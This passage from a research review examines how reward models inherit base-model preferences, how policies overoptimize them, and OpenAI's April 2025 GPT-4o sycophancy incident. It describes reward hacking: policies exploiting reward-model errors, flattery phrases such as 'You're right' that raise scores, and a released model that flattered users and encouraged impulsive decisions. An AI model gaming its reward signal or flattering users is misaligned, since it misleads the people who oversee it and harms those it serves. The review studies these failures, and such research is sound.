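The coverage analysis may explain why the gap persists. Labelers mostly compare responses for accuracy, clarity or safety, and rarely see two that differ only in whether they praise freedom or love, so their labels only weakly constrain how the reward model scores that difference. Labeling pairs chosen to differ in agency and communion might therefore close the gap with far fewer labels, but the researchers didn't try this.

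They also examined reward models that Yang and colleagues had trained on 632,000 pairs with their extra text-generation loss and on the Skywork pairs with the ordinary loss. The Llama-based and Gemma-based versions still differed strikingly in agency and communion.

The extra loss may be responsible, because it is meant to keep hidden representations close to the base model's. But these models also differ from the others in data mixture and training procedure. No matching pair has been trained on the same data without the extra loss, so we can't tell whether the loss preserved the gap or whether the gap would have remained anyway after training on this much data of this kind. The two reward models that put "LOVE" and "freedom" first in the original search were also regularized models from this developer, so they may be an unusually strong example. In the controlled runs, a smaller gap arose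 without the extra loss.

Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) could have a similar effect. All the controlled runs used it, and it restricts how training can change the network. Full fine-tuning might remove more of the base model's preferences, or remove them sooner.

### From single words to whole responses

Reward models normally score paragraphs, where a preference between two words might make little difference. Christian and colleagues argue that the preference will still show up in trained policies, because reinforcement learning favors the highest-scoring answers, but they didn't train any policies to check.

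Christian and colleagues began studying longer answers in 2025. There are too many to score them all, so they adapted an algorithm previously used to find prompts that break a chatbot's safeguards. It starts with filler text, uses the gradient of the reward to propose replacements for individual tokens, and keeps searching for ones that raise the score. For the Gemma-based model that had given "LOVE" 4.6 points, the search found "LOVE" between bold markers, which scored 9.0, and a bold marker followed by "LIFE.", which scored 9.4. When the prompt no longer asked for one word, a longer search ended in an ungrammatical string about "authentic Love" and imperfections, which scored 9.7.

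These results suggest that the preference for love isn't limited to one-token answers. They don't test the difference between model families, because the reported searches on the one-word prompts used only this reward model. In the weighted scores, the largest difference from Llama on the Gemma side was Gemma's tendency to begin an answer in bold. The reward model may have inherited its preference for bold markers along with the values, or labelers may have preferred formatted answers.

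The evidence from whole responses is better for another inherited taste. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly prefer text written by their own base model or a close relative. The responses differed in quality, but the researchers accounted for this by comparing how different reward models ranked the same text. If Qwen-based reward models rank Qwen's responses higher than Llama-based ones do, the quality of those responses can't explain the difference.

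Part of the preference came from the labels. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference data favored responses by Tulu models more than reward models trained on Skywork's data did. This is unsurprising, because the Tulu data included responses from one Tulu model and had been used by its developers to train another. But the labels don't explain all of the preference, which also appeared within each source of training data. Malik and colleagues note that other researchers had already found the same bias in general-purpose language models acting as judges.

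### Possible routes from base model to score

Developers remove a language model's output layer when they turn it into a reward model, so it isn't obvious how a preference in the output probabilities could carry over. The two models also use different vectors. The language model computes the probability of "love" from the hidden representation just before the word, while the reward model computes the reward from the representation at the end of the response, after the word has been processed.

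The later representation may still encode how strongly the model predicted the word. If labelers usually prefer fluent text that fits its context, training would teach the head to reward text the base model strongly predicts, and those predictions differ between Gemma and Llama. This would also help explain why reward models give higher scores to text from their own base model.

Christian and colleagues found, consistent with this account, that common English words tended to score higher than rare ones. The difference was significant in seven to ten of the ten reward models, depending on the prompt. After they allowed for positive words being more common, the pattern held in two models when the prompt asked for the best thing, five when it asked for the greatest and eight when it asked for the worst. They suggest that what the base model learned about word frequency may affect the reward.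 The evidence is weak because the result depends so much on the prompt and because common words may simply be more sensible answers.

Similarity alone could also explain the results. Gemma may represent "love" close to qualities that labelers reward, such as kindness, while Llama may represent "freedom" closer to them. Training on the same labels would then raise the scores of different words in each model, as the update rule implies, even if the head had no access to what the base model predicted. Both explanations fit the results so far. To distinguish them, researchers would have to change one of these properties inside the network and check whether the scores change too.

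Some of a base model's preferences disappear. In the pretrained-only Gemma models, likely answers to the question about the greatest thing included "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate". Christian and colleagues didn't find these among the top answers of the instruction-tuned Gemma models or of the reward models.

### Splitting a reward into features

A more direct way to inspect a reward model is to break its hidden representation into parts that people can interpret. Riggs (2024) did this in a blog post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, with a reward model built on GPT-J, an older open language model with about 6 billion parameters.

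A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to rewrite the hidden representation as a sum of a few meaningful directions, chosen from a large set. In its basic form it computes

f = ReLU(Wh + b) and ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where h is the hidden representation, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, each fᵢ is the strength of one feature, and dᵢ is that feature's direction. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make ĥ close to h while keeping most of the strengths at zero. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is active and guess what it represents. Riggs used a refined version of the method, with 32,000 features for each of six layers.

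One can test whether a feature affects the reward by removing fᵢdᵢ from the representation, running the rest of the network and seeing how the score changes. Doing this for every feature would be slow, so Riggs first estimated each effect from the gradient of the reward, then tested the 300 features with the largest estimates.

One feature was active on "I don't know". In one example, removing it raised the reward from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the score for web addresses and repeated text. Some raised it for polite exchanges or for admitting a mistake, and these were easy to exploit. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France increased its reward, and telling the user "You're right" increased it even more.

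Removing the features usually explained only part of such a change. Riggs looked only at the 2,000 pairs with the largest gaps in score, out of about 155,000. The autoencoders also worked poorly on later layers, which are closest to the reward. Readers of the post questioned whether the method found anything that looking at high-scoring responses wouldn't. One pointed out that the artificial examples might make the reward model look cruder than it is on ordinary responses.

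Riggs also counted phrases in the preference data. Secure web addresses appeared only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the preferred one in 199. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. The labels can therefore explain why both features lower the score, even if GPT-J had no bias against web addresses. GPT-J probably contributed the ability to recognize them. Riggs suspects that most of the features came from pretraining, but calls this an unsubstantiated hypothesis. Training an autoencoder on GPT-J before and after preference training could test it.

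### Regressing the reward on named properties

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, avoided the need to interpret features by choosing them in advance. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark whether each response in a dataset of 160,800 preference pairs had any of 19 properties, such as being harmless, helpful or eloquent. They then fitted

reward = αᵢ + Σ β_τ × (1 if the response has property τ, otherwise 0) + error

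The constant αᵢ accounts for whatever the two responses in pair i share, including the prompt. Each β_τ estimates how many points a property adds when the other listed properties stay the same.

They compared two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project. The developers had trained the first on three other datasets and the second on those plus the 160,800 pairs, which were about helpfulness and harmlessness. Harmlessness was associated with a reward 0.85 points lower in the first model and 2.09 points higher in the second, whose scale ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Labels can evidently reverse a taste when they address it directly, which fits the idea that the preference for agency or communion lasts because labels seldom address it.

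Agreement with the human labels rose from 57% to 74%, so the second model still disagreed with the labels on 26% of the pairs, even though it had trained on them. It got 8% of the pairs wrong that the first model had got right. Some of these pairs may have bad labels. Where both reward models disagreed with the human label, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with it only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where both reward models agreed with it. But GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models could also make the same mistakes in judging what is helpful or harmless.

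The remaining taste for eloquence could have come from either source. The second model's training data still included the three older datasets, and people may have rewarded eloquence in the new pairs too. Both reward models also used the same architecture. Applying the regression to reward models trained on the same labels but built on different base models would show which of the 19 effects depend on the base model, using ordinary responses instead of single words.

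## Observation: what happens when a policy is trained against the scores

Training a policy against a reward model's scores also raises the probability of responses that the reward model overrates. Developers take this risk because letting a reward model score new responses often gives a better policy than training on the ranked pairs alone.

### The gain from scoring new responses

Direct training, such as DPO, uses only the responses in the ranked pairs. Online training first fits a reward model to the same pairs, then has the policy write new responses and learn from their scores. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why online training so often gives better results. This is puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than its labels do, and sampling from the policy adds none.

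They first prove that under ideal conditions the two methods give the same policy. The policy that maximizes average reward plus entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are, gives each response a probability proportional to e^r(x, y). For two responses to the same prompt, the difference in log-probability then equals the difference in reward, so the policy and the reward model assign the same Bradley-Terry probability to every label. If policies and reward models can express the same set of rewards, and training finds the optimum, training against the best-fitting reward model produces the best-fitting policy. A similar result holds for DPO and training with a KL penalty.

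The experiments contradict this. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on the Reddit summaries, starting the policy and the reward model from the same supervised model and using the same preference pairs for both. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest became a new pair for DPO. Online and offline training therefore used the same loss and differed only in their training pairs. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each policy's summaries to human-written ones, as reported in a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

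| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Direct | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Direct, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online, starting from the supervised policy | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online, starting from the directly trained policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The last row is the most surprising, because a reward model fitted to the human labels could still improve the policy that had already been trained directly on them.

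Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the advantage of online training. Nearly tripling the training set by adding prompts barely changed the win rate, though it should have helped if extra samples simply made optimization easier. Online training still improved the directly trained policy when all the pairs came from the supervised policy, though the advantage should have disappeared if it arose because reward models gain more than policies from varied data. Reward models with a scalar head chose better among new summaries than implicit reward models did, but they were also more accurate on familiar pairs, so better generalization to new responses couldn't be the whole explanation.

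They propose instead that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. In a maze, for example, checking a route only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. Direct training has to learn the turns from the labels, while online training learns the check and then uses it to compute the turns. In effect, online training considers only the much smaller set of policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

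They argue that an implicit reward model doesn't get this benefit because it scores a response one token at a time. To give the first token the right probability, it has to account for the rewards of every way the response could continue.

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. With two-word summaries, online training raised the directly trained policy's win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary that the models didn't have access to. Online training barely changed the score, from 0.354 to 0.352, while another pass of direct training raised it to 0.358.

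The ROUGE-L test is weak evidence because a reward model that can't see the reference summary is likely to be inaccurate, and training against an inaccurate reward model should fail under almost any explanation. The test with pairs from the supervised policy also fits the proposal poorly. A smaller set of candidate policies should have helped there too, but online training that started from this policy only matched direct training.

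Razin and colleagues raise a more direct objection with their Hamiltonian cycle experiment, which showed that a model can learn to judge through token probabilities without learning to write. Implicit reward models are also sensitive to particular words, which could explain the lower accuracy that Swamy and colleagues found on familiar pairs. It is less clear why this sensitivity would stop mattering for two-word summaries.

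*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers some theoretical support to both sides. It constructs a case with a sparse true reward in which the two-stage method needs far fewer samples than DPO. It also shows that online DPO can outperform the two-stage method when policies and reward models can express the same set of rewards and that set doesn't include the true one. Online training could therefore have an advantage even if judging responses is no easier than writing them.

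Under all of these explanations, online training depends on the reward model's scores for unranked responses. Sampling new responses adds no human judgments, so any gain has to come from how the reward model generalizes from the existing ones. This dependence also exposes the policy to the reward model's errors.

### Measuring the failure with a simulated judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this failure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge responses throughout training would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as a stand-in and called its score the "gold" reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of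 these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and tracked both that model's score and the gold score.

One example shows how the scores diverge. A 12-million-parameter reward model chose the best of n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Chosen answer | Small model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
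| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The small reward model scored the right answer highest among ten answers, but among a hundred it gave a wrong answer a much higher score. The gold model also made errors, such as scoring the pothole answer above the sponge, and these experiments count its errors as correct.

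Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gain in gold score fits

R(d) = d(α − βd)

For reinforcement learning it fits

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The second formula can't be right for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite.

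### Where a best-of-n curve peaks

The slope of the first curve, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain peaks at α²/(4β). With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, round numbers chosen for illustration, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n ≈ 147.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
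| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten samples. Past 147, extra samples slowly make the chosen response worse, and it would take about 24 million to cancel the whole gain. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd.

Random error in the reward model can't produce this decline by itself. If a reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, a response that scores s above average has an expected gold score of

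s × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

above average. With noise a quarter as variable as the gold score, 80% of any apparent gain is real. The gold score then rises more slowly than the reward model's score, but it never falls.

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution, where a pattern it learned stops holding. For instance, longer answers might be better within the range of lengths the ranked pairs cover but worse beyond it. Best-of-n only chooses among responses the original policy wrote, so the responses that cause trouble with this method are rare ones that few ranked pairs resemble.

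### Reward-model size, data and the policy

Larger reward models gave higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size, while β fell smoothly as size increased, so the larger models helped mostly by delaying and softening the decline. This fits the idea that a better base model generalizes more reliably from the labels, although size and pretraining quality increase together here too.

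The amount of preference data had a less regular effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons were no better than one, while a single pass over 8,000 did substantially better, so the models needed more data rather than more training steps. Larger models didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to get past this threshold. That counts against the prediction that a good base model needs only a few labels, but Gao and colleagues mention that the result conflicts with other OpenAI findings and may be peculiar to this setup. Razin and colleagues trained explicit reward models on 2,000 pairs, starting from newer instruction-tuned models, and these did much better than chance.

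Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also nearly the same. Results from only two sizes are weak evidence of how a much more capable policy would behave, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for a policy able to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

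### Checking with a second reward model

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tried a similar check with human labels. They split their preference pairs in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two scores rose together at first, but then the score from the model used for training rose faster. With larger reward models, the scores stayed close for longer.

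This check catches errors that come from the particular pairs in one half of the data. It misses errors that both models make, and the two had the same pretraining data, the same kind of architecture and the same pool of labelers. If pretraining led both to overrate confident prose, both would score the policy as improving. The T5 experiments on ensembles showed that reward models with the same pretraining do share some errors. The gold-reward experiments have the same limitation, because Gao and colleagues built both the gold model and the smaller ones from GPT-3 models.

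### Newer base models and the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one and test it with newer models. Their theory gives an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that could answer a given prompt.

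The limit has two parts. A policy that has diverged by K can't gain more than σ√(2K), however much information it has about the responses. The second part comes from the number of comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of that many draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above average. If the comparisons set the lower limit, allowing more divergence can't raise the overall limit. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow with log(pM). For best-of-n, that means roughly doubling the number of samples when the number of comparisons doubles.

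To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model as the gold standard. They trained other reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, starting from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. For each of these reward models, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

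For the smallest model, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. On this curve, each extra label raises the peak score by less than the one before. Going from 600 comparisons to 6,000 adds 0.42 to √log M, while going from 30,000 to 300,000 adds 0.34 and takes fifty times as many new labels.

A line in log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so the smallest model's results don't establish the √log M form. The tests favored √log M more clearly for the two larger models. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the √log M fits fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%, still well above those for √M or M. They also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. Adding pairs for the same prompts might help less, as Hou and colleagues found for math.

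The theory leaves out what makes reward models useful, which is that comparisons of some responses help them score others. It assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent, the case in which every response has its own axis, so a comparison carries no information about any response outside it. The test prompts were all new, so almost none of the responses that the reward models scored had appeared in a comparison. Read literally, the theory predicts no gain for them. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for how well preferences carry over between prompts, which lets the formula describe the results without explaining them. They also used no human labels and trained no policies, although an idealized version of reinforcement learning, which reweights the sampled responses by their scores, gave similar curves.

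Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes work in which DPO and related methods got worse in much the same way when the policy moved far from its starting point. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a comparison of such methods in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion. Larger models therefore seem to help with or without a separate reward model.

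### Limiting the distance

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near its starting point, where the reward model is assumed to be more reliable, but distance is only a loose guide to reliability. A policy can add KL divergence harmlessly by changing its wording in ways that affect neither the reward model's score nor the true reward, while a small, targeted change can exploit an error in the reward model and add little divergence. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

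They also found that, at a given divergence, training with the penalty gave no better gold score than training without it. The penalty raised the reward model's own score at that divergence and made the policy settle sooner, so its effect on true quality was like that of stopping early. They caution that this could depend on their training settings. Even if the penalty only acts like early stopping, developers still have to know where to stop, and they can't learn that from the reward model's own score.

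### Labeling the current policy's responses

Developers can also keep refitting the reward model to new comparisons of the current policy's responses, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, and α and β stay the same throughout. The gains add up to

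k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The second term is the benefit of relabeling. Going from one stage to two adds 0.69βd, but going from three to four adds only 0.29βd. In this model, relabeling reduces the decline that β describes but not the ordinary noise reflected in α.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated relabeling with a simulated gold reward. Overoptimization shrank with each round as the reward models came closer to the gold standard, but the gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, though it left less room for optimization. Restarting would help if a policy could otherwise carry behavior it learned from one reward model's errors into the next round.

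*Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model. Before each round, the team gathered new comparisons using the latest version, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on a new policy's responses. They also started their reward models from chat-model checkpoints so that the reward model would have the same knowledge as the policy. Without that knowledge, the team reasoned, it might favor invented facts that it couldn't identify as false.

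A more recent report, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2: Open Agentic Intelligence* (2025), describes a way to update the judge without new human comparisons. The language model grades its own responses to open-ended prompts against written criteria. During reinforcement learning, the developers keep training this judge on the current policy's answers to tasks that a program can check. They hope this training will also improve its grading of responses that no program can check.

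Meta's approach requires labelers who can still tell which of two new responses is better. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers already found this hard when both summaries came from the same RL-trained policy. New labels also can't correct errors that the labelers share with the reward model. Moonshot's method works only if skill at judging checkable work carries over to other writing, and Hou and colleagues' results suggest that such transfer is unreliable.

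### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in the post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

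According to that post, OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals at once and adjusts the weight of each. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favor agreeable answers, so giving those ratings more influence pushes a policy toward agreement.

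The update had passed its automated tests, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the favorable results, and later called that decision wrong.

The case shows that changing the weight of one reward signal can harm a deployed product, even if the other signals stay the same. The ratings and the user trial both measured whether people liked an answer at the time, so the trial was unlikely to reveal that the ratings rewarded flattery. Checking one reward model against another has a similar problem.

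OpenAI's sycophancy incident doesn't show how well a reward model scored responses that no one had ranked. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how it used newer data and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and it thinks each may have contributed. It hasn't published the reward models, their scores or a run that left out the user ratings. The reward signal based on those ratings may have predicted them accurately for new responses, in which case the reward model generalized well and the fault lay in what OpenAI had trained it to predict. If the signal instead exaggerated a mild preference for agreement in the ratings, the failure would be overoptimization of the kind that Gao and colleagues measured. To distinguish these possibilities, OpenAI would have to compare the signal's predictions with real user ratings of the sycophantic responses.
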